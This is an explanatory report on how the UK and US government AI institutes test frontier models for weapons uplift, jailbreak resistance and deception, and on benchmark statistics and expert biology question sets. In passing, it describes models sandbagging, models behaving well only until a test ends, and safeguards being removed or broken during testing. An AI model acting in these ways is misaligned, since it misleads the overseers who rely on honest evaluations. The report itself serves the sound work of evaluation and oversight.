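# Government tests of AI models for jailbreak resistance, weapons uplift and deception

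## What governments test AI models for, and who does the testing

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what current systems can do. A few companies build such models and offer them to the public as chatbots or as agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Since late 2023, governments have run their own tests on these models, in many cases before release. The two most prominent testers are the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a US centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The US centre was called CAISI until 2026 and is now called CAISSI.

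Governments test AI models for many things, including hacking skill, but this report covers three: weapons uplift, jailbreak resistance and deception. Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the tools they already have. Governments worry most about uplift towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help, and a jailbreak is an input that gets that help anyway. Jailbreak resistance is how well a system's safeguards withstand attempts to get harmful help. Deception is behaviour by a model that leads people to a false belief, with evidence that the model represents the truth differently.

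### Three different kinds of property

Uplift depends on a person and a model together. In its simplest form it is a subtraction:

uplift = (success rate with the model) − (success rate with existing tools)

Nobody can attempt the same task fresh twice, so researchers compare groups. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes human uplift studies as evaluations in the style of a randomised controlled trial, the method doctors use to test drugs. If 20 of 100 beginners finish a harmless laboratory exercise with a web search, and 35 of another 100 finish it with a web search and a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Among trained chemists, 90 out of 100 might finish in each group, so the same model would give no uplift.

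A good deal hangs on what counts as existing tools. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* sets the model against things like internet search. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) explains uplift as help beyond what the person already knows. A model that recites a textbook gives plenty of uplift by FedScoop's definition and very little by UK AISI's, since the user could have found the textbook. For weapons the comparison with internet search is the one to want, because a would-be attacker has the internet already. The US government has not yet settled its own practice: NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first draft of guidance in November 2026, with comments open until February 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", now the US government's term for AI.)

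Jailbreak resistance is a property of the whole deployed system, not just the model. The company that runs a chatbot may train the model to refuse certain requests, screen both users' messages and the model's answers, and close the accounts of people who keep trying. A product that uses the same model without the screening is easier to jailbreak, though the model's knowledge is unchanged. Safe-makers rate a safe by how many minutes it holds against someone with stated tools. A figure for jailbreak resistance likewise means little until the tester says who attacked, for how long, and with how much knowledge of the defences. Because a system can get a perfect score by refusing everything, testers also have to count over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests, alongside successful attacks.

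Deception is something a model tends to do under certain conditions, which may not come up in a test. A false answer is not enough to show deception, since models also make ordinary mistakes, so the tester needs some evidence about how the model represents the truth. A model that recognises a test may also distort the result by behaving well until the test ends.

Deception can also distort the other measurements. When a model does badly on questions about weapons, it may lack the knowledge, or it may be sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below its ability. UK AISI raised a version of this problem in *Early lessons*, which says that AI systems might in future be manipulated to fail particular tasks, so their results would no longer represent what they can do. Strictly, testers would want to rule out deception before believing any reassuring result about uplift.

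### Safeguards on and safeguards off

A tester can examine a model with its safeguards on, off or partly on. With them on, the tester gets roughly what a customer gets, including refusals and filters. To turn them off, the company disconnects the filters and supplies a version of the model that does not refuse, which developers call a "helpful-only" model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company, which develops the Claude models, gave the US and UK governments versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. It says the helpful-only versions allowed precise scoring of harmful outputs and measurement of the model's abilities.

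Evaluators measure uplift with a model's safeguards off. The simplest reason is that when a model refuses to answer, evaluators can't tell whether it knows the answer.

Another reason to test models with safeguards off is that safeguards can fail. Someone may find a new jailbreak or steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Some developers publish the weights themselves. Anyone who downloads such an "open-weight" model can run it without the company's filters and retrain it until it stops refusing requests. Testing an open-weight model with safeguards off therefore comes close to testing what a determined user will have.

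Testing separately with safeguards on and off also helps distinguish what a model could contribute to an attacker from the chance that the attacker gets past the safeguards. Very roughly, the danger from a released model is the product of the two, and a test of weapons uplift with safeguards on measures only that product. If the result is low, testers can't tell which factor was small, and a single new jailbreak could quickly raise the chance of getting past the safeguards.

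A safeguards-off result overstates what the public can get from the model. It is nearer to an upper limit than to a forecast of harm from the chatbot on sale, and even that holds only if the evaluators have drawn out everything the model can do. Evaluators call this effort elicitation. UK AISI's methods include careful prompts, extra training, software tools around the model and, where necessary, breaking the developer's safeguards. The institute conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated actor could. Where evaluators have to break the safeguards themselves, a low score may only reflect a poor attempt at breaking them.

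Much therefore depends on whether companies hand over versions without safeguards. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026), developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. That does not mean they always do, and the announcement gives no breakdown by company.

Testers need to leave a model's safeguards on when they measure jailbreak resistance. They also need to test for deception on the version that people will use, because the training that removes a model's refusals may change its other tendencies too.

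### The vocabulary of a test

The British driving theory test will do to introduce the terms. It has 50 multiple-choice questions, and a learner needs 43 right to pass.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare models. An expert baseline is the average score of human specialists on the same tasks. Without one, a model's 60% on a chemistry benchmark could be a poor score or better than any chemist's. UK AISI compares models with experts or non-experts, depending on whose misuse it is worried about, and also with other leading models.

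The pass mark of 43 is a threshold, the level at which a decision changes. For a learner, the decision is whether they can take the practical test. For an AI model, it might be whether to delay a release or require stronger safeguards. UK AISI said it aimed to define in advance which results would count as crossing each threshold, so that nobody could change the criteria after seeing the results.

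A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so similarly, often near the maximum, that it no longer distinguishes between them. It may still show that a model has passed some level, but not by how much, or whether next year's model is more dangerous.

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the property in its name. A driving theory test, for example, should measure knowledge of the road rather than skill at multiple-choice questions. A test has predictive validity to the degree that its scores forecast what happens outside the test, such as which drivers later crash. AI testing is weak on both counts, as the US testers admit. NIST wrote in a post on measurement science that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone establish that the measurement is valid. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*,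 which accompanied draft guidance open for comment until March 2026, described consistent practices for ensuring validity as only beginning to emerge.

### The testers and their access

UK AISI has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. Its early priorities were misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), effects on society, systems that act autonomously, and safeguards. *Early lessons* describes three tiers of testing, which the institute called a work in progress. Automated tests take a few days and flag possible concerns. A surprising result leads to one or two weeks of partly manual work, and a serious result leads to several weeks of work with outside experts and perhaps a trial with human participants. The institute uses tiers because it has little time to test a model before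 release. It also declined to certify models because it judged the science too young for anyone to assure the public that a particular system is safe.

UK AISI's access depends on agreements with AI companies. The institute has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data, and the UK government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that all include commitments to work with the institute. Anthropic describes its work with the British and American testers as voluntary.

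The US body, now on its third name, began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called it "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". By late October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), presumably because an executive order of 29 September 2026 replaced the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Most of the centre's published evaluations appeared under the name CAISI.

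NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out a mandate to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Deception by a model is not on that list, nor was it among UK AISI's early priorities. The closest item in the US mandate is a duty to look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in foreign adversaries' systems. Neither the US list nor the UK priorities named nuclear or radiological weapons.

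MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the centre made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. CIO Dive reports that NIST later took down the May announcement.

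According to slides that NIST (2026) presented in March, a memorandum of understanding gives the centre privileged access to models before and after deployment, and a confidential channel for sharing results. It also waives the company's terms of service so that government staff may try to jailbreak the product. Research agreements with outside groups, such as the think tank RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, give access to private benchmarks.

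The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier company. It also mentions proposed legislation that would require some models to be evaluated before release. Testers need nobody's permission to evaluate open-weight models once the weights are public, and the centre has evaluated several Chinese models of this kind. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records that the centre and UK AISI jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026, around the time of its release.

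The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings national testers together to work on methods. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network itself has no access to models, and any access belongs to its members. Its output so far includes a list of key practices and open questions in evaluation. UK AISI reported that members developed this work further at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026.

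The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the exception to the rule that testing is voluntary. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can require documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents do not show whether the developer is complying, or if the model may pose a risk on a European scale, the Office can evaluate the model and request access to it, including its source code. A developer that withholds access risks a fine. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers, which allow the Office to investigate particular cases but do not establish routine testing of every model before release.

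### What a government adds

Companies test their own models with more time and fuller access than any outsider gets, so the case for government testing has to rest on things companies lack.

One advantage governments have is secret knowledge of threats. To judge whether a model's help matters, a tester must know where would-be attackers get stuck. UK AISI notes that detailed work on this often needs highly sensitive information about paths to harm and the people who might take them, which a company cannot simply request from an intelligence agency. CAISI chairs a taskforce called TRAINS, whose members include the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the departments responsible for defence, energy and homeland security. CAISI's mandate does not mention nuclear risks, but the Department of Energy's membership partly makes up for this because it runs the US nuclear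 weapons laboratories. The May 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

Another reason for governments to run tests is to keep the questions private. Once questions circulate widely, they or their answers can end up in a model's training data, and the score then partly measures memory. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that built a chemistry benchmark with the US centre, told FedScoop that this is why governments need their own tests, with questions no model has seen. A company can also keep its questions private, but it has little reason to show them to its rivals, and a test that only one developer uses cannot rank developers.

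A government can give every developer's models the same test. This makes the results comparable, which companies' own reports seldom are, provided the testers put equal effort into elicitation for each model. UK AISI listed how much effort to spend on each model as an open question. Voluntary agreements also cover only the developers that have signed them.

Independence should also be an advantage. UK AISI argues that outside testers have legitimacy because they don't have the conflicts of interest a company has in judging its own product. But governments have their own interests. The US centre's mandate includes both assessing American models and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which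 raised concerns about the centre's independence.

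## What a benchmark score can and cannot support

A government that tests a model gets a score, such as 72% on a set of chemistry questions. The score describes only how the model answered those questions on that occasion. The official deciding about a release wants to know whether the model would help somebody build a weapon, which the score does not measure directly.

### From score to ability to harm

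A tester must make two inferences to judge danger from a benchmark score. The first is that the model has some ability, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. The second is that people who have the model could do harm they could not otherwise do. Construct validity concerns the first inference, while predictive validity requires both to hold.

A benchmark score can overstate or understate a model's ability. It is too high when the model has memorised the questions, can guess the right option from the wording of the wrong ones, or finds the answers online during the test. It is too low when the model refuses to answer, misreads the format or deliberately holds back. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, adds that the company hosting a model may run a compressed or misconfigured copy that performs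 worse than the original. People who use benchmarks to compare products mostly worry about scores that are too high, but in a test for dangerous abilities, scores that are too low matter more because they make the model look safer than it is.

Automatic marking can also change what a test measures. A computer can easily mark a factual question, but a plan for a long project has many acceptable forms and needs a judge. The network warns that evaluators who automate their marking tend to shift towards tasks a machine can score. A benchmark meant to measure planning may then measure recall instead.

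A model's knowledge of chemistry adds to the risk of an attack only if lack of knowledge was what held the attacker back, and if a beginner can act on written advice and notice when it is wrong. Chemical and biological attacks are too rare for anyone to check weapons benchmarks against real cases, so testers rely on trials with harmless tasks and on expert judgement about how attacks happen. The network's guidance is that when a benchmark measures only something related to what evaluators want to know, they should use threat models and subject experts to make the case for the connection. Most question sets about weapons are of this kind, and the case for the connection can be weaker than the score makes it look.

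Researchers often compare benchmark results without basic statistics. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles about benchmarks. Only 16% of those articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The survey's own thesis rests on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Developers who train towards a benchmark can raise the score faster than the ability it is meant to measure.

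### The NIST draft on running a benchmark

NIST released draft guidance on how to run a benchmark, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for the technical staff who carry out tests. It divides the process into three stages.

Evaluators first write down what they want to find out, then choose a benchmark that suits that objective. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a practice-by-practice response from researchers at Princeton University, quotes a passage noting that high-stakes risk assessments may look at a model's best or worst behaviour, whereas most tests report an average. Weapons tests belong in that category because a government wants to know the most that a model can do.

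Evaluators next set the protocol, which covers every choice about how the test runs: the wording of the prompts, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts at each question and the scoring method. NIST offers four principles for this step: comparability, external validity (whether results carry over to real conditions), cost control and getting the best performance out of the model. These can conflict. For example, giving every model an identical prompt makes the comparison fair but understates the ability of a model that the prompt suits badly. Evaluators then write the code, run the test, keep records and look for bugs.

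NIST separates two sources of chance variation in a benchmark score. A model may answer the same question differently each time, and a different selection of questions would have produced a different score. NIST also warns that the usual statistics may leave out other influences, such as the format of the prompt. Adding questions does not average out the effect of format when every question uses the same one. Evaluators should consider reporting results for individual questions as well as totals, and should qualify their claims. NIST lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

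The Princeton researchers mainly object that these benchmarks measure accuracy and neglect reliability. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. An AI agent that succeeds 70% of the time may always complete the same seven tasks in ten, or it may fail unpredictably on any of them, and its average score is the same either way. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly. An unreliable model may still be nearly as useful for misuse as a reliable one if the user can check each answer and keep asking until one is right, but it is a poor guide for someone who can't check.

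As of early December 2026, NIST does not seem to have published a final version of AI 800-2. The network's July guidance still cites the draft. NIST has since issued a separate draft, AI 200-2, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own tests. The comment period for AI 200-2 closed in October.

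### How the International Network's guidance differs

The network's document agrees with the NIST draft but does not independently confirm it. The document follows the draft's order and refers readers to the draft for detail. The US centre hosted the network's members in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST said afterwards that the preliminary consensus reflected many of the centre's efforts.

The network's guidance adds most on elicitation. An evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts until the score goes up may be fitting them to those particular questions. The guidance therefore has evaluators divide the questions into three separate sets. They use the first, perhaps two to five questions, for an initial look. They adjust prompts and settings on the second, typically 70–80% of the questions, and report a score only on the remaining 20–30%, which they don't look at while tuning.

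Setting aside some questions for tuning and others for the final score is sound, but it leaves a small benchmark with few questions to score. If experts have written 100 questions, the final score may rest on 25 of them. A model that gets 60% of those right has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the tuning set matters more. Even so, a government that wants both strong elicitation and a precise score needs many more questions than it will report on.

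The network resolves part of the tension about prompts in the NIST principles. Evaluators should always mark every model's answers the same way, but they may vary the prompts to find out what each model can do at its best. When another AI model does the marking, they should compare its marks with human marks on a representative sample. They should also record whether safeguards were on or off, and why.

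The guidance does not cover how to write a new benchmark or how to interpret results, so it has little that corresponds to the third stage of the NIST draft. It also excludes tests of safeguards, studies of human uplift, and what it calls propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way and so include tests for deception. A government interested in weapons uplift, jailbreak resistance and deception will therefore find mainly guidance on question sets about dangerous knowledge. The network says it may address the other areas in future.

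### Accuracy on these questions and on questions like them

A score can describe performance on the questions in a benchmark or estimate performance on all questions of that type, and evaluators often don't specify which they mean. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

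Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different error bars. Suppose a model takes a 100-question test several times and always gets the same 60 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is 60%, with practically no uncertainty, because another run would give the same result. Its generalized accuracy is much less certain, because the model might score higher or lower on another 100 questions of the same type. The usual 95% interval for generalized accuracy runs from about 50% to 70%.

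With n questions, each asked m times, the squared standard errors are:

benchmark accuracy: W / (n × m)

generalized accuracy: B / n + W / (n × m)

W is the variation in a model's answers to the same question, averaged over the questions. B is the variation in its success rate from one question to another. Repeating the same questions shrinks the W term, but reducing B / n requires more questions.

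Many evaluators calculate error bars with a simpler formula, dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, explains that the result is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. It also notes that two models may differ significantly on the questions asked but not on questions of that type in general. A ranking that is correct for the test questions can therefore be misleading about the models' underlying ability.

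Keller and colleagues propose a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields that AI evaluators seldom use. In its simplest form it gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, and relates them to the chance of a correct answer, p:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = ability − difficulty

When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is 50%. When its ability is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%. The method treats the difficulties as draws from a wider population of questions, so it can estimate performance on questions outside the benchmark. NIST found that the method gave much the same accuracy figures as simple averages, with narrower error bars. The narrower error bars depend on extra assumptions about the data, which evaluators can partly check. Checking these assumptions can also expose faults in the benchmark.

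Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were the hardest for the models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. This should worry anyone who sets a pass mark by asking specialists which questions are hard, although NIST acknowledges that the labels may also be wrong for people.

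The method also reveals differences that don't show up in average scores. Some of the models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. On the task about reading simple tables, they answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On the task about logical fallacies, they answered each question less consistently, and their performance varied less from question to question.

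For weapons tests, a government usually wants to know generalized accuracy, since no attacker will ask exactly the questions in the benchmark. But the statistics assume that the questions resemble a random sample of the whole type, so the error bars don't account for specialists choosing questions in a non-random way. Specialists may favour topics they know, questions with clear answers, or material they consider safe to write down.

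### When a test stops telling models apart

Even a valid test can become saturated. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 widely used text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that level, they call the benchmark stagnated.

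Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in that gap:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / (standard error of the difference)

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index approaches 1 as the gap approaches zero. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had values of at least 0.7, including 14 with values of at least 0.9.

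The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They replace the number of questions with its square root so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate. On a 400-question benchmark where the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%, for example, using 20 questions gives an index of about 0.84 (high), while using all 400 gives about 0.03 (low). When the researchers used the actual number of questions across their whole sample, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, but the ranking from least to most saturated barely changed. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the count. The index also has no separate term for the maximum score, so it can be high on a test that all the best models fail.

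Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because the formula for saturation depends on the standard error, which is smaller when there are more questions. Tests written by experts seemed less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Tests with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones.

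A model that fails an easy test of dangerous knowledge probably lacks the ability, provided the testers elicited it properly. Once models saturate the test, meaning they score near the maximum, their scores can no longer offer that reassurance. The models may or may not be dangerous, and testers need a harder test to find out. This has already happened with some biology tests.

### A government test overtaken in months

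UK AISI's hacking tests show how quickly this can happen. The institute builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. Hacking is a different subject from weapons or deception, but few government tests have such a well-documented history.

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder tests in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. According to Shanklin's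 *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

The Zero Energy range went from too hard to too easy with little in between. One model scored zero and two scored 100%, so the success rate cannot be used to rank the two that passed. Time and cost still provide some information. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. If a future model succeeded in one hour for $5, the range could still be used to measure that improvement.

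The 12 successes in 12 attempts also illustrate the distinction in AI 800-3. They are good evidence about this network, because a run of 12 would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78%. But all 12 attempts were on a single test item, so the sample size for networks in general is one, and repeating the run does not increase it.

Here too, there are gaps between the score and the models' ability, and between that ability and real harm. Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave the model a head start, which makes the score a less pure measure of ability. The simulation had no security team watching, and the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do to a real company. It does show that the models could compromise a fairly well-secured network without human help when no one was defending it. That was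 enough for the National Cyber Security Centre to tell organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

### Secret questions and how to check them

A model can score higher on a benchmark if its training data included the test questions, a problem called contamination. Close variants of the questions can also raise the score, and the network's guidance notes that training on the benchmark's format alone may do so. The guidance suggests keeping the questions, the answers or both private.

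NIST has begun to build a service on that principle, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which it launched in July with a four-phase road map (NIST, 2026). Outside organisations supply datasets that nobody else can access, together with a task to perform on them. Developers submit models, and NIST tests them all on the same data in a closed environment. It plans to publish a leaderboard with each model's name, scores and measures of uncertainty, but to keep the data hidden. The arrangement suits weapons questions in one respect, because NIST designed it partly for data that their owners do not want to distribute.

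AITE does not test for weapons knowledge, however. It opened with results from a single model on three tasks, which involve quantum dots, genomics data and events in video, according to NIST's *FAQs*. NIST warns against expecting results on so few tasks to carry over to new ones. It protects the data as "controlled unclassified information", a category for government material that is sensitive but not classified, so classified questions would have to be kept elsewhere.

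Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they advise against relying on privacy alone to keep a benchmark useful. Only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few for a firm conclusion. In any case, privacy protects against memorisation but cannot prevent saturation when models really improve. As far as anyone has reported, newer models beat Zero Energy because they were better at hacking.

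A more serious problem with secrecy is that outsiders cannot find a test's mistakes. The Princeton researchers give an example from τ-bench, which tests AI agents on customer service tasks. Some of its answer keys were wrong, so the scoring penalised agents that had confidently done the right thing. On a checked subset with the known errors removed, nearly every agent's measured ability to predict its own success improved. The researchers could make this comparison because people had been able to inspect the tasks. Wrong answers in a secret weapons benchmark might go unnoticed for years and shift every score.

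In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) criticize AI companies for often publishing results from tests they built themselves with little documentation. OpenAI, for instance, changed a public biology benchmark from multiple-choice to open-ended questions when it tested o3. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such a change can improve a test, but outsiders cannot follow it without a full description. They also cite Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests as a warning about safety claims that outsiders cannot check.

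STREAM, a reporting standard developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, is a checklist for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. Under the standard, a report should state which threat a test is relevant to, how many questions it has, how the evaluators marked the answers, which version of the model they tested and which safeguards were on. It should give uncertainty estimates and describe any human baseline, including how the evaluators recruited the participants. It should also say what result would have ruled a dangerous ability in or out, and what evidence would prove the conclusions wrong. Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) gives broadly similar advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, asking evaluators to state the purpose of a test and document its methods.

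Some of this information is dangerous to publish. STREAM includes a request for a sample question and answer, which a developer may reasonably refuse to print for a weapons test. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show the sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and publish that party's statement in the report. The public then has to trust the third party, but doesn't have to rely on the developer's word alone.

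STREAM assesses only how a test is reported, so readers must judge the quality of the test themselves. A company could disclose everything about a poor benchmark and do well on the checklist. Reed and colleagues (2025) applied the standard to three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, they argue that fuller disclosure would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements to the tests.

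When a government writes its own secret benchmark, the institute that would normally vouch for a company's test is the author, so somebody else would have to inspect the questions and the marking. Another country's institute could do this if the two governments were willing to share the material.

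## Expert question sets on chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge

Most of the public evidence about what AI models know of weapons comes from questions that specialists write and other specialists review. Evaluators compare the models' answers with those of people who work in the field. Biology has the most tests of this kind and chemistry has a few. For nuclear and radiological weapons, very little evidence is public.

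### How specialists write and score the questions

A question set should start from an ability an attacker would need. In SecureBio's approach, which Cai describes in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, each test should measure one specific ability, and a suite of tests should cover the abilities that one kind of attack requires. If the threat changes, evaluators can build a new suite from the same tests. The questions are mostly about ordinary research that requires the same knowledge as an attack.

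A model that guesses at random will get a quarter of four-option questions right on average. Open-ended questions make lucky guesses rare but are harder to mark. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) at RAND automated the grading because assessments that rely on human specialists are often slow and expensive. They applied it to knowledge questions and to written instructions for common laboratory techniques.

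The best-known multiple-choice set is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released in 2024. It has more than 3,000 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. It is called a proxy because the questions test knowledge close to dangerous knowledge, a choice the researchers made so that they could publish them. The researchers also wanted to use the set to test unlearning, a technique for removing particular knowledge from a trained model.

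WMDP was never very hard for the best models. Even GPT-4, which was a year old when the benchmark appeared, answered about four in five of the biology questions correctly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives specialists' average score on the chemistry questions as 43.3% and uses that figure in setting a warning line for chemistry. Most of the models in the report had already crossed its warning line for biology. SecureBio's 2026 reports on new OpenAI models leave WMDP out of their knowledge tests, which is consistent with it no longer distinguishing between the best models. It is still somewhat useful for checking whether unlearning worked or showing that a small model knows little.

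*SciHazard* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, criticises WMDP and similar sets for testing recall of facts rather than situations in which someone could act on them.

### Who counts as an expert

UK AISI wrote two deliberately difficult private question sets, one for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. They cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of scientific software and general knowledge. PhD-level specialists averaged 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions. Models overtook the biology specialists in early 2024 and the chemistry specialists in the third quarter of that year.

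By December 2025 the institute had reported that models exceeded its expert baseline by up to 60%. This increase is relative to the baseline score of 38%, so the best model scored about 61% (1.6 × 38%) and still got roughly two in five biology questions wrong. Models passed the expert baseline on this test while still far from saturating it.

The baseline also depends on who takes the test. UK AISI counted "equivalent professionals" alongside PhD holders, giving the example of someone with four or more years in biosecurity policy. Such a person may know a great deal about treaties but little about troubleshooting a cell culture. Specialists in one area of biology will also do badly on questions from other areas. A model that beats the average score of such a group has shown broad knowledge, but it may still do worse than individual experts in their own subjects.

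UK AISI's longer tasks are closer to laboratory work. In late 2024, models first wrote experimental protocols that specialists judged accurate, and laboratory work later confirmed that such protocols were feasible. The best models scored up to 90% higher than the experts on troubleshooting.

### The Virology Capabilities Test and its successor

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) addresses the problem of breadth by giving virologists questions from their own narrow areas. Götting and colleagues published it in April 2025. Each question describes a virology lab problem, sometimes with an image, and lists factors that might matter. The model must identify which ones are relevant and what to change.

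Even so, the expert baseline is only 21.6%. The format may be part of the reason. If a question counts only when every choice is right, a virologist who judges each of five choices correctly 75% of the time will score about 24%. In a real laboratory, the same virologist can try something, see the result and ask a colleague.

Cai reports that GPT-4o matched the median virologist. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, a score of about 61% with OpenAI's biological filters switched off, roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra and level with Claude Opus 5.5. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives GPT-5.6 Sol, from June 2026, a score of about 54% without OpenAI's Codex software.

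A three-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another. VCT has 322 questions, so a score of 61% has a margin of error of about five points either way as an estimate of performance on virology questions in general. The leading models have similar scores, well below 100%. The remaining questions may be very hard, or some of the official answers may be debatable, but it isn't possible to tell which from the scores alone.

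SecureBio has since produced VCT-v2, a version that makes it harder to reach the right answers through shortcuts rather than knowledge. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on that version as well. This suggests that shortcuts did little to raise its score on the original, although the revision may also have made the test easier or harder in other ways.

SecureBio has three more knowledge tests, which its *2025 in Review* lists as non-public. GPT-6.2 Astra improved modestly on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test but did worse on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and on World-Class Biology, which covers facts that only a handful of specialists know. SecureBio concluded that the model was still very strong but had not improved consistently across subjects. GPT-5.6 Sol had already outscored every individual human specialist on each of the knowledge tests SecureBio had at the time, and got 68%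 on World-Class Biology. A government that used only VCT would see steady progress from one OpenAI flagship to the next and miss the decline on World-Class Biology.

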